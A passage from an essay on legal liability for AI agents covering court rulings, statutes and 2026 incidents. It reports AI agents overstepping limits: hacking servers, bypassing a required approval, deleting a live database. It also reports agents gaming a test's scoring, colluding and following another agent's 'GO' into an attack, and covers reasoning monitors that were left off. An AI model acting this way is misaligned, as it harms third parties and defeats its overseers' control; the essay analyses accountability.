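DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note, takes the Hamm and Air Canada rulings as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the Hamm ruling was not yet final in June because the judges had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The judges' reasoning also relies on how easily the clinic fixed the fault. A company that bought an agent it could not adjust might argue that it lacked this control, but it would then have to explain why it used the agent with customers.

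Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims its AI search summaries had made about a Munich publishing house, on pain of a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. In January 2026, people who searched for the publisher and accepted Google's suggestion to add the German word for "scam" got a summary that began with "yes", accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions, and connected it with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and one cited source did not mention the publisher at all.

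The judges held that the summary was Google's own content because it arranged information in its own words and order, made claims that no source had made, and came from algorithms that only Google could influence. Google objected that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a self-contained false statement even if readers could have checked it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

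LG München I also took into account that the publisher had no case against the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, as ordinary search engines do, the publisher would have had no remedy for a falsehood that took some research to expose. The judges gave the prospect of this gap, which would have been an accountability sink, as a reason for holding Google liable.

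The judges applied a German rule that lets a claimant get an order to stop whether or not the defendant was at fault, so the ruling does not settle when Google would owe damages. They also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained. Google has said it will appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

Four days later another German court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a perfume company's claim over AI-generated search content about imitation scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by a firm of intellectual-property lawyers, explains that the Berlin judges thought users would understand the answers as summaries of other people's websites, for which the search engine only supplied the technical framework. The two courts disagree about whose words an AI summary contains, but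 both rulings can stand because the perfume company relied on trademark and unfair-competition law and the publisher on its right to its business reputation.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich and Hamm rulings as converging with earlier ones in Frankfurt and Hamburg. He concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That conclusion is too strong for search engines, given the Berlin ruling, which he does not mention. It is more convincing for a company's own chatbot, because the public has no one else to regard as the author. But all of these disputes concerned text, so none of the judges had to decide who is liable when software suspends a payment or breaks into a server.

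### What California has ruled out

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) changed the state's Civil Code with effect from 1 January 2026. When someone sues a person or company that "developed, modified, or used" AI over harm the AI allegedly caused, "it shall not be a defense, and the defendant may not assert," that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers developers as well as deployers.

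Defendants can still present evidence about causation, about whether they could have foreseen the harm, and about the fault of any other person or company, including other defendants. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill because they feared that judges would read it as a ban on all such evidence, and the version that became law explicitly protects it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff stressed that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case, and knew of no defendant who had ever won with the defence that the bill abolished.

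An insurer in California therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent acted autonomously. It can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, and it may support this with much the same evidence of the agent's autonomy. This argument differs in law because the court must then consider what the insurer knew and should have done. That helps the plaintiff, but she must still prove every element of her claim.

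The invented figures for the insurer's incentives show how much such a statute could achieve. With an agent in place, the company expected to answer for one act in ten, partly because its excuse worked half the time. If the law makes the excuse worthless, that chance doubles to one in five, which is exactly the company's break-even point. Deterring the company would also require making harms easier to notice or to connect to it, and the Californian statute does neither.

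### A class booking at midnight

The connection is hardest to prove when an agent does something unexpected and harms someone who has no contract with the company. IMDA's working group tested the rules on a hypothetical case of this kind. Company Y offers an AI agent as a personal assistant. Y's terms make users responsible for what the agent does and include a warning that it may act unexpectedly. Alice, a user, stores her name, phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud company, Z. With each task, she tells the agent to ask before it takes any sensitive or high-impact step.

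One day Alice asks her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot get her details, and it hacks into Z's servers. The hack causes Z more downtime and loses it money. It also exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom lose money to identity thieves. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it classed the hack as a high-impact step that required Alice's permission, but concluded that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

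The instrument doctrine helps Z only a little, because it establishes that the agent is somebody's tool but not whose. Company Y runs the agent, Alice directs it, and another company built its model. Z has no contract with Company Y, so it would probably sue for negligence. To win, Z must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company, and that this caused a loss that was not too remote.

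A duty of care is hard to establish, even though the working group generally agreed that each company in the chain could foresee that its carelessness might harm outsiders. Courts in Singapore also require proximity, a close enough relationship between the two sides. Company Y may never have heard of Z. If it owed Z a duty, it might owe one to every business whose computers its agent could reach, and judges are reluctant to recognise a duty that broad. Some members replied that companies that release agents for mass use, and are expected to keep them patched, should have such victims in mind. The group did not settle how far such a duty would extend.

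Next, Z has to show that somebody was careless. The supplier's browser tool worked properly and clicked where the agent told it to. Alice gave sensible instructions, and nobody could expect her to watch the whole booking. The model's developer should have trained it to obey instructions and avoid crimes, and Company Y should have tested the agent and given users a way to approve risky steps. But if they did these things reasonably well and the hack happened anyway, Z has no negligence claim against any of the four.

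Even if Company Y skipped some tests, Z must still prove that better testing would have prevented the hack, and the model's training, Company Y's design and Alice's instructions all contributed to what the agent did. The agent's recorded reasoning suggests that more careful wording from Alice would not have helped, since the agent considered an instruction and then set it aside. But that record may be inaccurate, because the explanations a model generates do not always match how it reached its answer. Z would also need training data and code that belong to other companies. Some members of the group thought that courts could handle this as they handle other technical disputes, while others thought it was uniquely difficult.

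Foreseeability matters again here because defendants are liable only for the types of harm they could reasonably foresee. The claimant does not have to show that anyone foresaw how the harm would happen. A company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts cannot escape liability by saying it expected only bad trades, because both are financial losses. In Alice's case, some members argued that a cyberattack is an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Others answered that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so people who use them accept the risk.

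The Business Times column retells the story and adds that nobody could have predicted the hack. That seems too generous to the defendants, given the working group's own evidence. Members had heard of a real agent that needed approval from its company's head of engineering to release a bug fix, could not reach him because he was off work in another time zone, and bypassed the approval. It did what Alice's agent did, though on its own company's system. AI agents then carried out real break-ins in 2026, and each published incident makes it harder for the next company to say it could not have known. Publicity does less to establish proximity, since Company Y can know that agents sometimes hack servers and still have no relationship with Z.

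Strict liability would avoid many of these problems, because Z could claim without proving that anyone was careless. The working group considered letting victims sue any one of several companies in the chain, with the companies then dividing the damages among themselves. Some members objected that the losses could be unlimited and that careful and careless companies would be treated alike. The columnist repeats the second objection and concludes that companies would lose their incentive to test.

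Strict liability still gives companies a reason to be careful, because careful companies cause fewer accidents. If each hack costs $1 million in compensation, a company whose agents hack ten servers a year pays $10 million, while one whose better-tested agents hack a single server pays $1 million. The worry about unlimited losses is more serious, and the group discussed capping them or applying strict liability only to high-risk uses.

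Most members of the working group thought that the common law could deal with many cases involving agents, but they expected claimants, especially consumers, to have serious practical trouble proving their cases. Defenders of existing law can cite the group's main conclusion on legal principle, but it doesn't show that claimants would win in practice.

### Defective products and the European directives

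Product liability is an existing form of strict liability that could apply to agents. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defective product, whether or not they were careless. Singapore applies it only in narrow circumstances that exclude losses from AI, and American courts generally do not allow product-liability claims for purely financial loss.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Judges will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume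 a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

These rules on evidence address the problem that worried the Singapore group, but they would not help the victims in its example. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Z, a company, is excluded. The customers whose documents the agent exposed are individuals, but the directive covers data only when it is destroyed or corrupted. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the money the customers lost to identity thieves, nor does it cover discrimination or invasions of privacy.

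The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. In claims for negligence and other fault under national law, it would have let judges presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, so people in Europe who suffer only financial harm from an agent will have to rely on national law.

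### Who could sue the insurer

The customer with the flooded kitchen is in a much better position than Z because she has a policy. She can sue for breach of contract by showing that the policy was valid, that it covered the flood and that the insurer has not paid. She does not need to know about the manager's target for cutting payouts or prove that anyone was careless. If the insurer relies on a clause that lets it withhold payment while it investigates suspected fraud, it will have to give the court some ground for suspicion, and its agent's suspension of the claim should not be enough by itself. The insurer may have a claim against the data vendor for supplying an out-of-date record, but that does not cancel what it owes its customer. Product liability law helps her little, since the agent delayed a payment and did not damage her kitchen.

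On the same invented figures, she might have a 0.9 chance of connecting the loss to the company, and the company's excuse would certainly fail. The insurer's liability would then depend on whether she sues. If half of all customers in her position sued, the insurer would expect to be held liable for 45 of every 100 wrongful suspensions, far above its break-even point of 20. If only one in ten sued, it would expect to be held liable for 9, and wrongful suspensions would be profitable. Moffatt waited 15 months between first asking for a refund and winning 650.88 dollars. Many policyholders would give up sooner, and the insurer could further reduce the number who sue by settling with anyone who complains loudly enough.

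Suppose the agent also falsely warned other insurers that the builder who priced the repairs inflates his estimates. The builder has no policy to sue on. If he sued in negligence, he might have the same difficulty as Z in establishing a duty, but the reasoning in Munich would help him, because the warning was the insurer's own statement about his business. A German court that followed that ruling could order the insurer to stop repeating the warning, without asking whether anyone had been careless. But the builder would first have to find out that the warning exists, and he may notice only that insurers have stopped sending him work.

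## What companies said when their agents caused harm

Like that builder, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, knew little about its own case. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into one of the agency's data portals. The agency found out in September, when OpenAI emailed it. Nobody in Australia had noticed the break-in, so a company trying to disown its agents would have had little reason to send that email. But the email arrived almost 12 weeks late, in an inbox meant for tips from the public.

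The table compares four incidents from 2026. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents in the first three. Both named their own models as the cause, and neither denied that it was accountable for them. But both controlled when other people found out, and OpenAI also decided what outsiders could investigate.

| Incident | Did the company name the agent as the cause? | Did it accept responsibility? | What explanation came out? | What followed? |
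|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Yes | Yes, most fully in August | A technical report, and an outside study of one week of the agents' conduct | OpenAI paused some training and tightened its monitoring |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare portal, June | Yes | Yes, in September and October | An email, an apology and testimony to parliament | Australia plans a regulator and compulsory reporting; police opened no investigation |
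| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Yes | In part | Misconfigured tests | Anthropic searched its logs for similar cases |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database, April | Headlines did | Unclear | A "confession" that the agent wrote | Unclear |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual refusals reduced, and described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

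That statement credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pieces together a fuller sequence of events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. He points out that OpenAI learned it had attacked Hugging Face when it asked the company to revoke some credentials and heard that they no longer worked. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had noticed its agents misbehaving on its own network without knowing where else they had been. By OpenAI's timeline, its first alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

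OpenAI accepted much more blame on 26 August. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed" and that the incident "should never have occurred". It also listed mistakes by its staff. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI had software that reads a model's recorded reasoning and raises an alarm, but had not turned it on for these tests. It estimated that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Axios reported the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

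OpenAI also tried to explain the agents' behavior. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the marking system to reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores. OpenAI found that a similar kind of cheating had become more common during one of the main model's training runs and that the training had then reinforced it. Nobody ordered the attack, but OpenAI's training may have rewarded the habits that led to it, so an investigator can look for causes in the company's decisions as well as in the software, as with the Challenger disaster.

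This is a fuller explanation than most companies give after an accident, although OpenAI limited how much of it outsiders could check. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, report on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title as the full report, they took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

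The outside study therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did that week, but not its account of the missed warnings or its claims about better monitoring. The missed warnings embarrass OpenAI, which makes its admission more believable. Its claim that its current monitor would have caught the attack needs an independent test, because the claim makes the company look good and OpenAI says it improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. METR has since called for independent investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that one aim is to find out whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes, and that a full investigation could take months.

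OpenAI paused some training of models it meant to release, put its largest planned training run on hold and locked away the model mainly responsible. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alarms, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By Davies's test, this may be the most useful change, because it gives particular people the power to intervene. Hugging Face got help with its investigation and access to OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity programme, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI. OpenAI's published list of remedies does not include compensation.

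### Twelve weeks to an email

When OpenAI published its long account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, its security team had known about the Medicare break-in for two weeks, but Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not yet heard about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

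Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. The agent copied non-public figures and internal files, but OpenAI later found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The agency's staff check that inbox once a day, so they read the email the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office heard about the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

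The email described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server and said that "an OpenAI model" had identified a way to exploit it. OpenAI named its model as the actor and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. But the wording resembles the tips that outside researchers send to such inboxes, even though OpenAI's own agent had used the vulnerability to take files. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's version of Australian news reports, adds that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the government learned of the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met.

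OpenAI apologised publicly in late September for the breach and for its slow response. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had waited to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

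Of the four incidents, this one comes closest to Bovens's definition of accountability, because an elected forum questioned a named executive and passed judgement on his answers. But Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible, since other people's agents will attack them too, but it leaves victims paying for some of the prevention.

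OpenAI seems to have changed its behaviour. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. As a result, he said, it had told the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The link that Davies describes as broken, between the people affected and the people in charge, had started to work again, at least for governments. Nobody has shown whether a small business would be told as quickly.

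The consequences so far apply mostly to future breaches. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted every recommendation of a review his government ordered after the breach. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies that develop the most advanced models will have to report incidents rapidly to a new regulator with the power to impose financial penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI may escape punishment. ABC News said it was unclear whether the break-in violated any Australian law, and HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

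Companies can currently choose whether to tell the victims of a break-in like this. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and would welcome a duty to report. Such a duty would raise the chance that somebody notices the harm, which is part of the formula for the insurer's incentives. It would work best if the penalty for hiding a breach were much larger than the penalty for the breach itself. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, which would have a similar effect.

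### Anthropic's tests and PocketOS's database

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic named its models as the cause but also implied a human mistake, since models do not usually configure their own tests. The word "misconfigured" does not identify who made the mistake, which matters when a developer shares its testing with other companies.

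Three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the Hugging Face break-in and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. If that review also turned up the three breaches, Anthropic found them because OpenAI's agents had already made the news, and OpenAI's disclosure may have done more to expose them than any duty to look for them.

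PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, is the only ordinary deployer among the four. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay, retells the incident from press reports. In late April, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody had to confirm the deletion. The agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, and most headlines said that an AI had gone rogue.

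Like Grok's apology, the confession came from software, which is not accountable to anyone. It shows that the agent had been given written rules against what it did, but not why the deletion was possible. According to Brinsa, somebody had left the agent with access to delete live data, and the cloud platform did not require a second confirmation. PocketOS could have restricted the access, the cloud provider could have added the confirmation, and Cursor and Anthropic had some control over how the agent responded to its rules.

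A car rental business that lost its bookings would have had a contract with PocketOS and could have demanded an explanation. PocketOS may not have been able to give one, because three other companies held much of the information it needed. Brinsa's account is second-hand, so it is better evidence of how responsibility can be divided among suppliers than of how PocketOS treated its customers.

### Two readings of "rogue"

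Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer-protection regulator, thinks that talk of rogue agents lets companies off too easily. At an event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that AI companies have sometimes described their systems as acting beyond human control, but that later reviews of audit trails showed those systems carrying out instructions.

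OpenAI's and METR's reports describe agents that helped one another to cheat on a test. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately did this between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI quotes one agent that called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then went back to the goal of finding a solution. Other agents refused to take part. Another hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An audit trail of that exchange would show that the agent followed an instruction from another agent, not from a person.

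In his published remarks, Ferguson gave no example to support his claim, and the public cannot check audit trails that remain private. He may have seen records that the public has not, since his agency can demand them from companies. The two August reports are based on transcripts and logs that others could in principle examine, but OpenAI supplied them and has an interest in showing that no employee ordered an attack. METR and Redwood reached their view of the agents' conduct independently, which strengthens it. They relied partly on the agents' recorded reasoning, which can be inaccurate, but this does not weaken the evidence from the messages between agents or the break-in itself.

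On the evidence so far, Ferguson is wrong about Hugging Face if "instructions" means orders to do what caused the harm. OpenAI told its agents to find and exploit weaknesses in test software, but nobody told them to attack another company. He is closer to right if setting a goal counts as instructing an agent in how it reaches the goal. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues showed how much that difference matters.

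Neither reading implies that the agent should take the blame. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI never argued that it wasn't responsible because nobody had ordered the attack. It had chosen the test, reduced the agents' refusals and left the monitor off, and a court could examine each of those decisions without settling whether the agents were following instructions. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports similar advice from Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, who told a Washington audience in October that "the lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company". He meant that the law would judge the company's own conduct. Other panellists warned that liability is harder to establish when no person intended the harm.

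Ferguson's reading could help a company that wants to disown its agent. If liability depends on the instructions a company gave, its best defence is an audit trail with no harmful instruction in it. The insurer would have one, because its manager asked only for less fraud. Ferguson himself might not accept that defence. Brinsa points to his 2024 dissent in an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI tool could write consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that the provider of a tool with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only when it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law.

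That standard concerns customers' intentions, so a court would have to stretch it somewhat to cover an agent's conduct. If a court did, the warnings of late May would be strong evidence that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents might do. The insurer's position would depend on whether anyone had read the complaints. An insurer that never checks why its agent suspends claims would have less reason to know than one that does, so the standard might give insurers a reason not to check. A rule based on whether the insurer should have checked would avoid this, and negligence law already works roughly that way.

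Ferguson also suggested that the FTC could treat AI developers as it already treats companies that fail to disclose data breaches. Its power over those companies does not depend on who instructed the agent. That power would apply more naturally to a delay like OpenAI's than to the break-in before it, if the FTC had jurisdiction over the harm. As Brinsa notes, no court or statute has yet adopted Ferguson's view.

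### Which agents make the news

These incidents are public because somebody detected and disclosed them. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, most of which have never made headlines. Kwon's concession about Services Australia suggests that many victims would not have found out on their own. OpenAI was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for further cases, using its own models to read much of the material. A company that deploys an agent to answer customers' emails will not search on that scale, so its agent can do as much harm per customer with far fewer incidents becoming known.

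The companies that disclosed the most also had unusual reasons to do so. Governments were deciding how to regulate them, and after July the companies could expect journalists to look for more break-ins. An AI developer also loses less by admitting that its software did something alarming than, for example, an insurer would by admitting that its claims agent acts unpredictably, because the developer's admission advertises what its product can do. In its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models.

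More importantly, OpenAI did not profit from either break-in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not even improve their test scores. The forecast concerns acts that profit the company, such as suspending honest claims. When a company gains almost nothing and its reputation suffers badly, the formula also predicts an apology. The incidents of 2026 therefore count against a crude version of the forecast, in which any company will blame its agent whenever it can. They provide little evidence about whether a company will blame an agent that has been saving it money.

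Air Canada and the German beauty clinic, both ordinary deployers, came closest to disowning their chatbots in the defences they offered. Both were answering individual complaints about misleading information, without a parliament or the international press watching. An insurer facing a complaint about one suspended claim is in much the same position, and it may never have to explain the suspension in public unless the customer sues.

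## Crimes that no person intended

Suppose the customer with the flooded kitchen does sue, and the insurer's records show why its agent suspended her claim. The agent doubted her builder's estimate, so it found one of his old passwords on a public website, logged in to his accounting server and copied three years of invoices. Nobody at the insurer asked for this or knew about it. If a claims handler had done the same, a prosecutor could have charged him and probably the insurer too, but when an agent does it, there may be nobody to charge.

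A civil court can often make a company pay without finding that anyone there meant harm, but most serious crimes require a guilty mind. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended the act, knew about it or consciously ignored a risk. Criminal law is therefore the hardest test of the view that the law already binds deployers.

### Borrowing an employee's mind

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the intentions of its staff. Under American federal law, since a 1909 Supreme Court ruling against the New York Central railway, a company is guilty when an employee commits a crime in the course of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally considered only the intentions of the few people who direct a company, until Parliament extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes in 2023. Under either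 rule, some person must have had a guilty mind. An AI agent can't meet this requirement, because the law treats it as a tool.

An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI agents can no longer defend a civil suit by arguing that an employee acted for his own reasons. It does gain a defence against criminal charges, because a prosecutor would have convicted the company by attributing a claims handler's crime to it.

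Prosecutors can sometimes prove what a company knew by combining what its employees knew, as a federal appeals court let a jury do in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England. This could matter for OpenAI, where the team that saw the warning signs in May and the leaders who let testing resume in July knew more together than any of them did separately. But courts have been much less willing to establish a company's intent by combining the thoughts of several people.

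Under the rule of wilful blindness, a person can also count as knowing a fact if he believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court set out this test in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The rule would probably cover a manager who heard that the agent was using other people's passwords and then switched off its logs, but it would not cover one who never wondered how the agent worked. The forecast that organisations will disown their agents is largely about managers of the second kind.

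Legislatures can also create crimes that require no guilty mind. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the power to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it. This is close to Davies's test, under which people are accountable for what they can change. But Park's fine was 250 dollars, and American courts accept such offences mainly where the law protects public health or safety and the penalties are light, whereas hacking can carry years in prison.

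### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The offence that best fits the builder's case requires the defendant to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer".

Most of these are easy to prove. The Act applies to companies as well as individuals. A protected computer includes any used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every machine connected to the internet. Copying invoices counts as obtaining information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to a computer were up or down for the person using it. They were down for the insurer, which had no right to the builder's password. Lack of authorisation would be harder to prove if the agent had read pages the builder had left open to everyone.

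Whether the insurer accessed the system is less certain. In civil law, the agent's login counts as the insurer's because the insurer was using the agent as a tool. A criminal court might accept that too, although judges usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

The case then fails on "intentionally". The manager wanted less fraud, and no one at the company had the builder's server in mind. Even if she knew that agents sometimes break into computers, taking that risk was reckless, not intentional. The Act has an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to a defendant who accessed the computer intentionally. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's note, similarly concludes that intent is hard to attribute to a company that had no idea what its agent was doing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University,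 told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that lawmakers had written such standards for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

The insurer would have a weaker defence if the agent broke in again. If its staff had read the log of the first break-in, left the agent's access unchanged and used it on other builders, a jury might infer that they wanted the result. The law excuses the company for a break-in it did not expect, so the company has a reason not to read the log.

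The builder can sue under the Act if he has lost at least 5,000 dollars, but he must show that the insurer violated it, so he also has to prove the missing intention. He cannot use the Act to sue the developer over a careless product, because Congress excluded civil claims for negligent software design. He would have to rely on the general law of negligence, and like the hacked cloud company in the Singapore working group's example, he has no contract with anyone involved.

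### AI henchmen

Now suppose the manager does want the invoices. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the people who instruct them and willing to break the law for them. Without such an agent, the manager has to find somebody who knows how to get into a server, and that person might refuse or report her. If the police catch him, prosecutors can offer him a shorter sentence for testifying against her. They can also charge them both with conspiracy, which requires at least two people. If she uses an agent, prosecutors can do neither, because software cannot be sentenced and does not count as a second person.

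Existing law already covers the manager if she orders the break-in outright. Under federal law, anyone who wilfully causes another to commit a criminal act is as guilty as if she had done it herself, and prosecutors have long used similar rules against people who send children or unwitting couriers to commit crimes. The manager intended the crime, and the instruction she typed may be better evidence than an accomplice's memory. But she may be able to delete the instruction, which she could not do with an accomplice's memory.

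The henchman argument is stronger when she gives no order to break in. Suppose she tells a human investigator that she needs to know what the builder really charges and doesn't care how he finds out. If he hacks the server, he is guilty, and the company may be guilty through him. If she gives an agent the same message and it hacks the server, there may be no guilty person. Unless a prosecutor can show that she expected a break-in, the company has obtained the invoices without committing a crime.

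Agents do not always obey, though. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested carried out most requests to cheat, but reporting a false die roll is much less serious than hacking. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, even with their usual refusals reduced.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to build on this by requiring developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, and by giving agents legal duties without rights. Recognising a crime may not be the main difficulty, since at least one of OpenAI's agents had doubts about the attack and carried on. The proposal would do less to stop a manager who wants an agent to commit crimes for her, since she could choose a model built without the refusals or pay someone to remove them. It would help more where buyers just want their claims processed and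 take whatever agent the market offers.

### Judging the software by what it does

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, a 2024 essay, the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose replacing the search for intention with objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done or foreseen. A court could presume that an actor intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the software would bear the legal consequences. The essay applies this approach mainly to defamation and copyright. Under American defamation law, liability depends on a speaker's state of mind, partly so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs, and Ayres and Balkin point out that software has no such freedom to protect.

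That argument works well for civil claims, but a person facing prison does have a freedom to protect. The Supreme Court ruled in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not tell jurors to presume that people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, because this relieves the prosecutor of proving intent. The presumption that Ayres and Balkin describe would conflict with that rule if a prosecutor used it to convict a manager of intentional hacking. Congress could still rewrite the offence to require only recklessness or a failure to take reasonable precautions.

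Juries may infer intent from evidence, including a program's design. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, for spoofing, which means placing an order intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. His program placed a small order that he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the market to move the price. He argued that honest traders also cancel most of their orders. But his program cancelled its large orders after a fraction of a second, as soon as anyone began to fill them, or once the small order had gone through. Its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy.

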